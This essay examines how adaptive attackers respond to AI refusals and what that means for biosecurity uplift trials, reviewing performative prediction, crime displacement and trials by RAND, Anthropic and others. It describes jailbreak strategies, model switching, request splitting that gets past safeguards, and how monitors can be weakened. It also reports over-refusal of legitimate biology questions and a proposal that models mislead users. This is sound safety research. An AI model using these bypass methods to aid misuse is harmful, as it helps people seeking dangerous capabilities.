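Computer scientists have developed a related theory for institutions that act on predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) studies predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed distribution, $D$. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with a distribution map, $D(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of data that a model with settings $\theta$ meets after deployment. Their $\theta$ describes the institution's model, so it corresponds to Lucas's policy parameter $\lambda$ and not to his $\theta$. If $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the model's loss, or penalty for error, on a case $Z$, its average loss after deployment is

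$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

The settings appear twice because they determine both the model's predictions and the cases it has to predict.

Institutions usually deal with changing data by retraining. They collect new data, fit a new model, deploy it, and repeat. A model is performatively stable if it is already the best model for the data that its own deployment produces:

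$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

Retraining a stable model gives the same model again, but a different model, with its own effect on the data, might have a lower loss. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and some invented numbers make the example easier to follow.

Suppose a coin comes up heads 70% of the time if nobody makes a forecast, and the chance of heads rises by one percentage point for every four points that a forecast is above 50%. A forecast of 70% raises the chance to 75%. A new forecast of 75% raises it to 76.25%, and repeated updating settles at a stable point of about 76.7%, where the forecast matches the coin. A forecast of 90% would be wrong, since it produces heads only 80% of the time. But its average squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 at the stable point, because it makes the coin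 more predictable.

A stable safeguard can be a poor one. If every attacker switched to a method missing from a filter's training data, retraining the filter on the attacks it caught would not change it, and the attackers would still get through.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss function is well behaved and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. The second condition may not hold for attackers. A small fix to a filter could disable a bypass that many people use, and all of them might change methods at once.

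The basic theory also leaves out time. $D(\theta)$ describes how people behave once they have finished adapting. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) notes that adapting could take hours for drivers following a navigation app and years for people applying for loans. Some later versions of the theory make the new distribution depend on the previous one as well as on the model. Modelling attackers would need a version like this, because they don't forget a bypass when the developer changes the safeguard.

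The main weakness is a lack of data. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has measured a distribution map in the real world. Researchers instead invent the map, or add an invented response to a real dataset. Measuring a map would require deploying a series of models and recording how people respond to each. This could be expensive or unethical, and it would not show how people would respond to models that were never deployed. An uplift trial that randomly assigned people to two or three different safeguards would measure only two or three points on such a map, though this is still more than most of this literature has.

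### Strategic classification

To predict how people respond, researchers need some account of what they want and what it costs them to get it. Strategic classification, a special case of performative prediction, provides one. A person starts with features $x_0$ and changes them to

$$x = \arg\max_{x'} \big(u(x',\theta) - c(x',x_0)\big),$$

where $u$ is the value of the result they would get from the model and $c$ is the cost of the change. A loan applicant, for instance, may alter their finances to satisfy the bank's model if a loan is worth the trouble. The standard version assumes that this doesn't affect whether they would repay. Similarly, a person who disguises a dangerous request still wants the same dangerous information.

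Suppose someone will spend up to 10 hours to get a set of requests answered, and knows how long each way of getting past a safeguard takes. The developer is considering three safeguards. The numbers are again invented.

| Safeguard | Quickest way past it | Time needed | What this person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rewording the requests | 1 hour | Rewords them |
| B | Searching for a bypass | 6 hours | Searches for one |
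| C | Developing a new attack | 40 hours | Gives up |

Suppose a developer runs a trial with safeguard A, and every participant gets past it by rewording their requests. The developer then runs the reworded requests through safeguard B, which blocks all of them, and concludes that B would stop these participants. This is the mistake Lucas described, because the participants reworded their requests only after finding that it worked against A, and with B they would have searched for a different bypass.

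In this example, the person's choice of method changes with the safeguard, but the 10 hours they are willing to spend and the time each method takes do not. A developer who knew these quantities could predict what the person would do under any of the three safeguards. Many economists responded to the Lucas critique similarly, by building models around people's preferences and the technology available to them, which they expected to stay the same when policy changed.

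This is difficult. Rudebusch points out that statistical tests have rejected the stability of some of those newer models too. A person's limit of 10 hours might also change if a refusal convinced them that the model contained valuable information, or if they had already worked for nine hours and felt close to succeeding.

### Best responses and worst cases

A worst-case tester would report that all three safeguards can be broken, even though, according to the table, C would stop this person. Adversarial testing is a search for the highest success rate any permitted strategy can achieve, whereas the economic approach estimates the success rate of the strategy a person would actually choose, given their aims, the effort and expense involved, and what they expect to work.

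The two answers are the same if attackers care only about success, know every strategy and can use any of them without effort or expense. Kehrenberg and colleagues treat adversarial attacks as one more way to generate a distribution map, so the mathematics of the two fields overlaps. In practice, the answers differ because strategies take effort or money and attackers have limited knowledge. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider it unrealistic in most settings to assume that users know a model's exact parameters, since users normally see only its outputs. A person who wrongly believes that getting past safeguard B takes 20 hours will give up, even though they would have succeeded in six.

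The two approaches would need different trials. An adversarial tester wants to know how much harm is possible, so they would give participants the best bypass available, and perhaps an expert to help them use it. An economist who follows Lucas wants to know what people would choose once they understood the safeguard. Participants in that trial would need time to learn how the safeguard behaves and a reward that makes persistence worthwhile. The organisers would need to try more than one safeguard and ask participants what they expect to work.

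Neither trial can replace the other, because a novice may never find the best bypass alone but could still use it if someone published it.

### Where the analogy is weak

Lucas was writing about economies, so his argument applies to uplift trials only by analogy. The analogy is weakest on what people know about the policy. Lucas thought that outsiders could predict people's responses only if both understood the policy in the same way, and he concluded that governments which want to forecast citizens' behaviour must tell them what the policy is. Developers have good reason not to tell attackers how their safeguards work. When a policy follows no announced pattern, Lucas expected people to learn about it gradually and respond in ways that economists couldn't predict. If this also holds for attackers, keeping a safeguard's details secret may slow them down but also makes their behaviour harder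 to forecast.

Economic models also describe the combined behaviour of millions of people, so individual differences tend to cancel out. But misuse may depend on a few people who are unusually persistent or well connected. A correct prediction of how the average person responds to a refusal could still be badly wrong about those few.

In another respect, trial organisers are better placed than Lucas's contemporaries, who had one history to study, in which policy changed at the same time as many other things. Organisers can randomly assign people to different safeguards and observe how their behaviour differs, which measures $\theta(\lambda)$ directly for those safeguards. If they test the safeguard that the developer will deploy, they don't have to extrapolate from an old policy to a new one, though they still have to extrapolate from paid volunteers to real attackers.

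## How attackers respond to refusals, and what a fixed trial arm leaves out

An attacker can respond to a refusal in at least six ways, and a short trial with a single model shows only some of them.

The simplest response to a refusal is to give up. The person may have been only mildly curious, or may worry that the provider will report them to the police. Some people give up on the model but carry on with web search, which organisers can observe in a trial. Others drop the whole project, but organisers will rarely see this because volunteers run no legal risk and are paid to do the task.

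People can also try again within the same session, which any safeguarded arm will show, but retrying after a refusal often fails. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025), an automated attacker held five-turn conversations with six models and succeeded in 54.7% of them. The models refused the opening request 29% of the time, and the attacker succeeded in only 6.64% of those conversations. The paper attributes this to the refusal staying in the conversation and making the model more likely to refuse again. That may be right, but the requests refused at the start are presumably also the most blatant ones, which would be harder to get answered anyway. Success also depends on skill. In *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), a user study, people who already knew about bypasses tended to get more detailed answers, while some novices failed on every attempt. Persistence may also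 be becoming less effective. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) tested sixty models and found that newer ones hold their position more often when a user pushes, although its scenes were not about misuse.

Attackers who learn across sessions use their failures to improve later attempts. A two-day trial shows at most the start of this process. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of 1,405 bypass prompts shared online, identified 28 accounts that kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days.

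Many people get a bypass method from someone else instead of inventing one. The same study counted 803 accounts that created or shared bypasses. *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, contains many bypass prompts that are exact copies of ones circulating online. Volunteers who have to work alone can't ask others for a method, so organisers see this behaviour only if they let participants look for published methods or supply one themselves.

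The attacker can also switch to another model, a textbook or a knowledgeable friend. A trial with one model rules out most of this by design. The attacker can also wait, perhaps for somebody to publish a bypass or for a freely downloadable model to catch up, and someone who already has a working bypass may save it for later. A trial that lasts a few days can't show either.

| Response to a refusal | What a short trial with one model shows |
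|---|---|
| Giving up | People who go back to web search, but rarely people who would drop the project |
| Trying again in the same session | Most of it |
| Learning across sessions | The first day or two |
| Getting a method from someone else | Only what the organisers allow or supply |
| Switching to another model or source | Only the return to web search |
| Waiting | Nothing |

### Uplift when the strategy depends on the safeguard

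Let $s$ be the safeguard, $a(s)$ the strategy a person chooses in response to it, and $Y$ the outcome, such as a score on the task. The uplift that remains once people have adapted is

$$U(s) = \mathbb{E}[Y(s, a(s))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(\text{control})],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the attackers of interest. The safeguard appears twice because it affects both how well each strategy works and which strategy people choose. A static arm is a safeguarded arm that holds the strategy at some fixed $a_0$, so it measures

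$$U_0(s) = \mathbb{E}[Y(s, a_0)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(\text{control})].$$

In practice $a_0$ is whatever the trial's rules lead people to do, such as rewording requests for an afternoon and then searching the web. The control term is the same in both formulas, so the error is

$$U(s) - U_0(s) = \mathbb{E}[Y(s, a(s))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(s, a_0)].$$

This can be positive or negative. The static arm understates uplift if attackers find something better than $a_0$, and overstates it if the organisers give everyone a bypass that most attackers would never get hold of.

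Suppose, as a made-up example, that the control arm scores 20 and attackers have two strategies. They can reword their requests to the model being tested and fall back on web search if that fails, or they can switch to a less capable model that answers everything.

| Safeguard | Score if people reword | Score if people switch | Uplift in a static arm | Uplift if everyone picks the better strategy |
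|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 45 | 38 | 25 | 25 |
| Strict | 24 | 38 | 4 | 18 |

In the static arm, participants reword refused requests under both safeguards. The organisers would report that replacing the weak safeguard with the strict one removes 21 of the 25 points of uplift, or 84%. If everyone who faces the strict safeguard switches models instead of rewording, the stricter safeguard removes only 7 points, or 28%.

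Not every attacker will switch. If a share $p$ do and the rest keep rewording, uplift under the strict safeguard is $4 + 14p$. If one in five switches, uplift is 6.8 points, fairly close to the static arm's result.

The two measures agree exactly if everyone would have chosen $a_0$ anyway, as happens here with the weak safeguard. They also agree if the choice doesn't affect the outcome, for example because every other model is only as helpful as a web search. The errors could also cancel by chance, if some attackers do better than they would with $a_0$ and others give up. To compare two safeguards, the static arm only has to be wrong by the same amount for both. But a stricter safeguard will often send more people elsewhere, and then the errors differ.

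The choice of control arm matters just as much. In the example, the 18 points of uplift under the strict safeguard all come from the other model, which attackers could use even if the tested model did not exist. If participants in the control arm could also use that other model, they would score 38. The tested model would then add 7 points with the weak safeguard and nothing with the strict one.

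Reflection, an AI developer, ran a comparison of this kind before it released its model Beam. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten novices used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another developer's model, to plan the reconstruction of a virus, without knowing which model they had. Reflection wanted to know how much risk the release would add to what was already possible, and another AI model is a sensible control for that purpose. But the trial was too small to answer that question, and Reflection acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant.

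A government that wants to know how capable attackers have become should keep web search as the control. If five developers release equally helpful models and each uses the other four as its control, all five will find no added uplift, even though attackers are far better off than they were with only a search engine.

### Do attackers use the responses that trials exclude?

The argument that static arms misstate uplift holds only if the trial's rules exclude some of the responses available to attackers, attackers use those responses, and using them changes the outcome.

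Volunteers do adapt, as the students in OpenAI's 2024 study did, and a longer trial would give them more time to learn. Even then, they cannot switch models if the rules allow only one. Zhang and colleagues avoided this limit by letting participants move between several models.

The claim that attackers use these other responses is more controversial, because many attackers may be unskilled, lazy or easily deterred. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence for such doubts. Creo and colleagues assembled more than 2.2 million real chatbot conversations, including some from hacking conventions, and analysed about 104,000 of them using measures of complexity such as vocabulary variety and compressibility. Bypass attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary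 chat. In the only dataset that covered a long enough period, attempts did not get more complex over time, while the chatbots' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. The researchers conclude that ordinary users are stuck at a certain level of complexity and that talk of an arms race is exaggerated.

This is decent evidence about how inventive most users are, but it is weaker evidence about misuse, for two reasons. First, Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a bypass attempt if software rated the user's messages as toxic, so a person who politely asked for dangerous biology would count as a normal user. Second, a simple bypass attempt can still work, and they warn that laypeople could copy more sophisticated methods from researchers.

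Laziness is also a poor reason to expect people to stay with one model, since inventing a bypass is hard work and opening another chatbot takes a minute. A lazy attacker may therefore be more likely to switch than a diligent one. The objection is much stronger for people who are easily deterred. They may stop at the first refusal, and a static arm in which volunteers keep trying would then overstate their uplift.

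Reports from AI providers show both kinds of behaviour. Computer Weekly, covering Google's findings from January 2025, reported only a "handful" of cases in which hackers made low-effort attempts to get past Gemini's safeguards with publicly known bypasses. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing attackers who obtained anonymous access to models through professional intermediaries and automated account registration. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also reports that the attackers the company catches increasingly appear to use several models.

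OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, and the user paused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI then found posts online that matched the report, though almost nobody had viewed them.

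The refusal did not stop this operation. But the wider effort behind it had at least hundreds of staff and its own locally run Chinese models, so this case is weak evidence of what a lone novice would do. OpenAI learned what happened only because the user came back. A provider can't distinguish a person who gives up from one who moves to a competitor, because both stop sending requests. We therefore can't use providers' reports to estimate the example's $p$, the share of refused attackers who switch.

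Even if $p$ is small, the average can hide large gains among the few people who matter most. In the example, the average gain is 6.8 points when one attacker in five switches, but each attacker who switches gains 18.

### Do other routes lead anywhere?

Switching to another model or using a bypass changes the outcome only if the attacker gets useful answers that way. One can object that other leading models also have safeguards, that models without them are weaker, and that a bypass may degrade the answers.

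Models differ widely in how often they refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) put the same 141 biology research prompts, some harmless and some with potential for misuse, to 19 leading models. The share flatly refused ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models. Three models failed to refuse even a separate set of 15 prompts that every model should refuse. Others gave a warning but then helped, which a count of refusals would miss.

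Mahato (2026) found a similar split on legitimate biology questions in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 refused 33.1% and 32.0% of them, while Google's Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. A blocked biologist therefore has as much reason to switch models as a blocked attacker, so a provider can't treat switching as a sign of bad intent.

Mahato uses "uplift" to mean a change in benchmark results relative to some reference form of model access. No people took part, so his figures don't measure human uplift. His main contribution is a way to work out which layer of a safeguard did the blocking. He takes the share of risky prompts a system blocks and subtracts the share of matching harmless prompts it blocks. On one set of 47 matched pairs, the older Claude Opus 4.5 refused all 47 risky prompts and 21 of the harmless ones, a difference of 55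 percentage points. Mahato then placed filters after the model. One added nothing, and another reduced the difference by 4 points.

Without this breakdown, a tester might have credited the filters with a result that came entirely from Anthropic's own refusals. Trial organisers could make the same mistake with a safeguarded arm. If they don't record which layer blocked each request, they can't predict what participants would do if the developer changed only one layer. Mahato also sent each question as written, so his figures cover only a person's first attempt, not what they do afterwards.

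Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, did model the next step. Their attacker has a strong model with safeguards and a weak model without them. The weak model will answer anything but doesn't know enough to complete the task. The attacker splits a dangerous request into parts that look innocuous, puts these to the strong model, and uses the weak one to combine the answers. For a set of harmful tasks $T$, Brown and colleagues define misuse uplift as

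$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share that the weak model completes alone. This has the same form as $U(s)$, except that the control is a weak AI model instead of web search.

To measure it, they needed questions that strong models can answer but refuse to, and that weak models get wrong. They generated 4,800 candidates, and only 50 biology questions passed all their filters. For each strong model, the table gives the percentage of these questions that the attacker answered correctly using the best of four existing bypass methods, and the percentage using Brown and colleagues' improved way of splitting requests.

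| Strong model | Asking directly | Best of four existing bypasses | Splitting the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 81.2 |

The best strategy depends on the model, which is direct evidence that $a(s)$ changes with $s$. Splitting requests worked much better than existing bypasses on GPT-5 but slightly worse on the other three models. A tester who had settled on existing bypasses in advance would have concluded that GPT-5 was much safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (18.7% versus 46.7%), although an attacker free to choose does about equally well with either. Brown and colleagues also found that splitting lowers accuracy when a model would have answered the question directly, so attackers have little reason to do it until the model refuses.

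The size of the effect is less certain. The questions are multiple choice, and Brown and colleagues describe the weak model as close to random guessing. If each question has four options, guessing gives 25%, and the misuse uplift with GPT-5 is about 26 points, not the 49-point gap between splitting a question and asking it directly. Brown and colleagues counted an answer as correct if several strong models agreed on it, without having experts check. A program did the splitting, so the results don't show whether a novice could sensibly divide up an unfamiliar problem, which takes some understanding of the subject.

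Providers can also look for attackers who split up their requests. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that keeps each user's most suspicious requests and judges them together. With the better of the two judge models they tried, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. An attacker who expected such a monitor could still make it much less reliable, and it depends on the provider recognising the same user across conversations.

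### Substitution between types of terrorist attack

Economists studied how determined attackers respond when one route becomes harder long before chatbots existed. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. Using quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988, Enders and Sandler's *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993) found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other kinds of hostage-taking and assassinations. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes the substitution as one for one, with terrorists moving to other operations that took similar planning.

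Later work suggests the same. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention programmes, summarises a 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley that combined five studies of airport security. Tighter security was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings in each period and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, and the effect on the total was not statistically significant. The evidence is thin. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they largely re-examine the same events, and Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. Counting attacks also gives a hijacking and an assassination equal weight.

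Metal detectors did stop hijackings, but a count of hijackings alone would have missed any shift to other attacks, such as kidnappings. A safeguarded arm with one model can miss substitution in the same way, because it measures how much help people get from that model and not how close they come to their goal. If anything, substitution should be easier for a refused chatbot user, since two chatbots are much more alike than a hijacking and a kidnapping. On the other hand, terrorist groups had members, money and experience of several kinds of attack. A novice who depends on a chatbot because they have none of these may have fewer alternatives.

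### Displacement of ordinary crime

Criminologists call crime that moves elsewhere after a prevention measure displacement, and they have found less of it than the terrorism studies would suggest. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or riskier in a particular setting. Displacement was uncommon, and where it occurred it was usually smaller than the reduction in crime. Crime sometimes also fell in places the measure did not cover, an effect called diffusion of benefits. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon.

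CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* reports that 38 of the 69 studies that looked for displacement found some sign of it. This less reassuring count doesn't contradict Guerette and Bowers, because a study can find that some crime moved even though the measure prevented far more than it displaced. Of the 33 studies that looked for a diffusion of benefits, 30 found one.

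Research on locks and street lighting may be a poor guide to refusals. If it did apply, $p$ would be well below one, and a static arm would be wrong by less than the worst case, but most of it concerns crime that moves to a nearby street. A person who rewords a request or uses a bypass changes tactics, and one who opens another chatbot changes target. CREST found only three studies that observed a change of tactics and one that observed a change of target, and it warns that this gap matters for crimes such as terrorism, where offenders choose both with care. Much ordinary crime is also opportunistic, whereas someone prepared to spend months on a weapon has already shown more commitment than a burglar who goes home after finding a better lock.

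Refusals could also have a counterpart to diffusion of benefits. Someone refused by one chatbot might assume that all of them will refuse, or that someone is now watching, and never try another. Trial organisers could look for this by giving volunteers a second model and recording how many open it after a refusal.

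## What trials with safeguarded models have found

Some trial organisers left participants to deal with refusals on their own, some gave them a working bypass or let them switch between models, and some turned off part of the safeguards. Each choice allows some of the ways an attacker could respond to a refusal and rules out others, so a trial's result is hard to interpret without knowing its rules.

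### Teams left to deal with refusals

RAND ran one of the earliest trials, using two chatbots available in summer 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). For each of four fictional scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had a chatbot, which RAND identifies only as LLM A or LLM B. Teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. Experts scored the biological and operational feasibility of each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), and RAND combined the two into a single viability score.

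Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. The difference was far from significant (p = 0.64), but the trial had only eight teams with a chatbot and four without. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better.

RAND gave the teams general guidance on bypasses, but LLM A still refused so many detailed questions that its users fell back on web search. LLM B's refusals were easier to get around, although one team sometimes needed four or five attempts to get an answer, and others lost time checking its answers. Getting more answers didn't visibly improve scores. Teams with LLM B averaged 2.96, compared with 3.64 for teams with LLM A, and one team that felt it had got the information it needed from LLM B received the lowest score of the twelve.

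Walsh (2024) explains in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND added a team partway through its study because some teams were struggling to get past the safety features. The new team's members were skilled at bypassing them but had no background in biology or in planning operations. Their plan scored 5.24, the highest of the 15 in the study. The study also included two teams with little knowledge of biology or chatbots.

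After studying the chat logs and talking to the team, Mouton and colleagues rejected the explanation that the other teams had lacked only a bypass. They attribute the biological part of the team's plan mainly to careful reading of published research, and the team did not rely on the chatbot for its central tactics either. Its score also isn't quite comparable with the others. Because the team started late, only four experts graded its plan instead of eight, and they skipped the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have left the team at about 4.7, behind a team with LLM A that scored 5.11.

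RAND's rules allowed more persistence than most later trials did. Teams could retry for weeks, share methods among their three members and return to web search, but they couldn't switch to another chatbot.

The trial's main gap is that no team had a model without safeguards. Refusals may have blocked useful help, or the 2023 models may not have been capable of giving much. RAND concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models' abilities. The poor results with LLM B, which refused less, fit that conclusion, but for LLM A the trial can't distinguish between the two explanations.

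### One bypass for everyone

The three-arm trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025 includes the missing comparison. Its 24 participants, eight in each arm, had backgrounds in science or engineering but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours to write virus acquisition plans, which biosecurity specialists graded with a rubric. Participants in the safeguarded arm also had a "Refusal Tool", which applied a bypass that an expert red-teamer had developed.

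The helpful-only group did significantly better than the safeguarded and control groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Anthropic concluded that the bypass used in the trial made the model's answers much worse, and warned against assuming that all bypasses do this.

The organisers fixed the strategy $a_0$ by giving everyone the same bypass. This was a sensible way to save time, since skilled red-teamers in Anthropic's public challenge had needed much longer than 16 hours to find a universal bypass. But the trial therefore tested how useful one bypass was to novices, not what they would do if a model refused.

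Anthropic's warning looks well founded, since the bypasses that Zhu and colleagues later tried on Claude Opus 4.6 reduced its accuracy only slightly on average. If the tool had used one of those bypasses, the safeguarded group might have finished much closer to the helpful-only group.

Technical faults also make the result harder to interpret. Participants in the safeguarded group initially had trouble reaching the model and the tool, so Anthropic gave them three days instead of two. Staff confirmed that the tool could draw out relevant answers about virology, and they helped anyone who reported an error. But a novice who received a poor answer may not have realised that anything was wrong.

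The extra day would tend to raise the group's scores, and the faults would tend to lower them. If the extra day more than made up for the faults, the group's failure to beat web search is more striking. Otherwise, the faults may have caused some of the lost points that Anthropic attributes to the bypass. Participants may also have found the tool awkward and used it too little. The final scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

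### What eight people per group can detect

The safeguarded group's result is also easy to overread because the groups were so small. Let $d$ be the true difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations, and let $n$ be the number of people in each group. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it must be at least about

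$$d \approx (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With $n = 8$ the square root is 0.5, which gives 1.4 standard deviations. This formula assumes the spread of scores is known. A t-test uses an estimate of the spread from 16 people, which raises the result to about 1.5 standard deviations.

| True difference, in standard deviations | Chance of detecting it with eight per group |
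|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1.0 | 46% |
| 1.5 | 80% |
| 2.0 | 96% |

This trial would have missed a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers often call large, about two times in three. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with 80% probability would take 64 people per group. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a stricter standard of 95% probability, and the smallest difference that eight people per group can detect at that level is about 1.9 standard deviations. With ten people per group, as in Reflection's trial, the smallest difference detectable with 80% probability is still about 1.3 standard deviations.

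The invented trial described earlier shows how this can mislead. Its control, safeguarded and helpful-only arms averaged 20, 30 and 60 points. If these are the true averages, the safeguarded model provides 10 points of uplift. With eight people per arm and a standard deviation of 15 points in each, the trial would detect that difference only 24% of the time, but would detect the 30-point gap between the safeguarded and helpful-only arms 96% of the time. More than 70% of such trials would therefore show the same pattern as Anthropic's, with the helpful-only group significantly ahead of both others and no significant difference between those two.

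The gap between the helpful-only and safeguarded groups is better evidence. With eight people per group, an observed gap must be at least 1.07 standard deviations to reach significance in a t-test. Small trials tend to exaggerate the differences they detect, so the true gap may be smaller. Even so, the trial is decent evidence that participants using this bypass lost much of the help the unprotected model could give, but weak evidence that they got no help at all.

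### Several models and benchmark questions

Participants in the trial by Zhang and colleagues had much more freedom. Those with AI access could use any combination of the available models, which included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and several of Anthropic's Claude models. Most of the 57 participants worked at the data company Scale AI or the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Ten came from mostly non-scientific backgrounds and alternated between working with and without AI over two months. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with AI or without it.

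The tasks came from eight benchmarks. Overall, accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory work with viruses, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%.

The overall gain of 4.16 reported by Zhang and colleagues is an odds ratio, although they describe it as novices with AI being 4.16 times more accurate. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%, so novices with AI were roughly three and a half times as accurate as those without it. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

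### The 89.6% figure

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI access gave no indication of having trouble getting past safeguards. They infer that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use of AI in biology, but the way they got this figure doesn't support such a strong conclusion.

After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph about how it had gone. The organisers suggested topics, such as moments when participants felt stuck or when the AI was unhelpful, misleading or frustrating, but didn't mention refusals or safeguards. A language model then labelled the responses, and one label was for participants who described struggling with safety filters or refusals. Of the participants with AI access, 10.4% received this label, and the 89.6% figure covers all the others.

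The figure therefore counts anyone who didn't mention safeguards, even though those people gave no information either way about whether safeguards hindered them. The paper's abstract describes everyone in the figure as having "reported little difficulty", and Scale AI goes further in its own summary, stating that nearly 90% indicated there were no meaningful barriers.

A measured bypass rate would be the share of refused requests that people eventually got answered. This could differ widely from the share of participants who give no indication of difficulty. Suppose that of 100 participants, 80 never meet a refusal, 10 meet one and complain, and 10 meet one and move to another model without saying so. Then 90% give no indication of difficulty, although nobody has got past a safeguard.

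The labelling also looks unreliable. A separate label for refusals by an AI model was applied to 24.7% of participants with AI access and 22.1% of those without it, although the second group had no model to refuse them. The published percentages for the AI group all correspond to whole numbers out of 77, but the trial had only 57 participants, so they may not count individual people. RAND's team with LLM B also shows that participants can feel they are getting what they need while producing poor work.

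*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with help from AI models, understates how many of the eight benchmarks were likely to trigger safeguards. It argues that only one was. When Anthropic ran its new classifiers on the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025, they blocked 72.3% of the questions or the model's sample answers. Anthropic hadn't expected to block everything, because the test leaves out some clearly hazardous information.

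However, most participants probably never encountered those classifiers. Anthropic introduced them with Claude Opus 4, which became available halfway through the trial. Only 11% of participants used that model, while a third of all messages went to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The benchmark singled out in the blog post was a long design exercise in virology. When Zhang and colleagues gave it to four models without human users, two of them refused most or all of the prompts. It was also the only benchmark on which novices with AI did no better than those without, scoring 53.4% against 58.2%. The safeguards may have caused this, but the organisers had also given all human participants the key scientific paper, which they think removed much of the AI's advantage, and only about 15 people did the exercise. The large overall uplift came from the other seven benchmarks.

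*Novice Uplift?* makes a stronger objection about switching. The organisers justified offering several models partly by noting that attackers can combine them to get around safeguards, but they didn't track whether participants changed models after a refusal. Their platform logged nearly every query, but the usage figures they published give each model's share of all messages, which can't show which model participants used after a refusal.

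Zhang and colleagues suggest that models should sometimes give plausible but misleading answers instead of refusing, because a refusal is easy to recognise and may prompt a determined user to look elsewhere. The logs could have provided some evidence on whether attackers respond this way, but testing the recommendation itself would require randomly assigning people to the two kinds of safeguard.

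The participants weren't typical novices. None was an expert in biology, but some had experience testing language models, and the group included professional red-teamers, who might handle safeguards more easily than most people. But the organisers paid by the hour, offered no bonus for good answers in most of the written tasks, and let people stop once they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly check. A more motivated attacker might have kept going.

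### Laboratory work with the classifiers switched off

Hong and colleagues gave participants a similar choice of models but asked them to do physical work. Three of the five tasks were core tasks, and the main measure was whether participants completed all three. Four of the 77 with AI access did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This trial is weak evidence about deployed systems because refusal training was the models' only safeguard. There was probably little for the models to refuse anyway, since the tasks used harmless materials and the organisers kept them separate so that they did not add up to a dangerous procedure.

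The analysis plan treated refusals as an ordinary part of using AI. Hong and colleagues specified in advance that they would handle dropouts and rule-breaking with a treatment policy strategy, which compares everyone's final results by assigned group, whatever happened along the way. They didn't list refusals among the events that needed separate handling. If a model refused and the participant watched a video instead, the participant's result still counted in the AI group.

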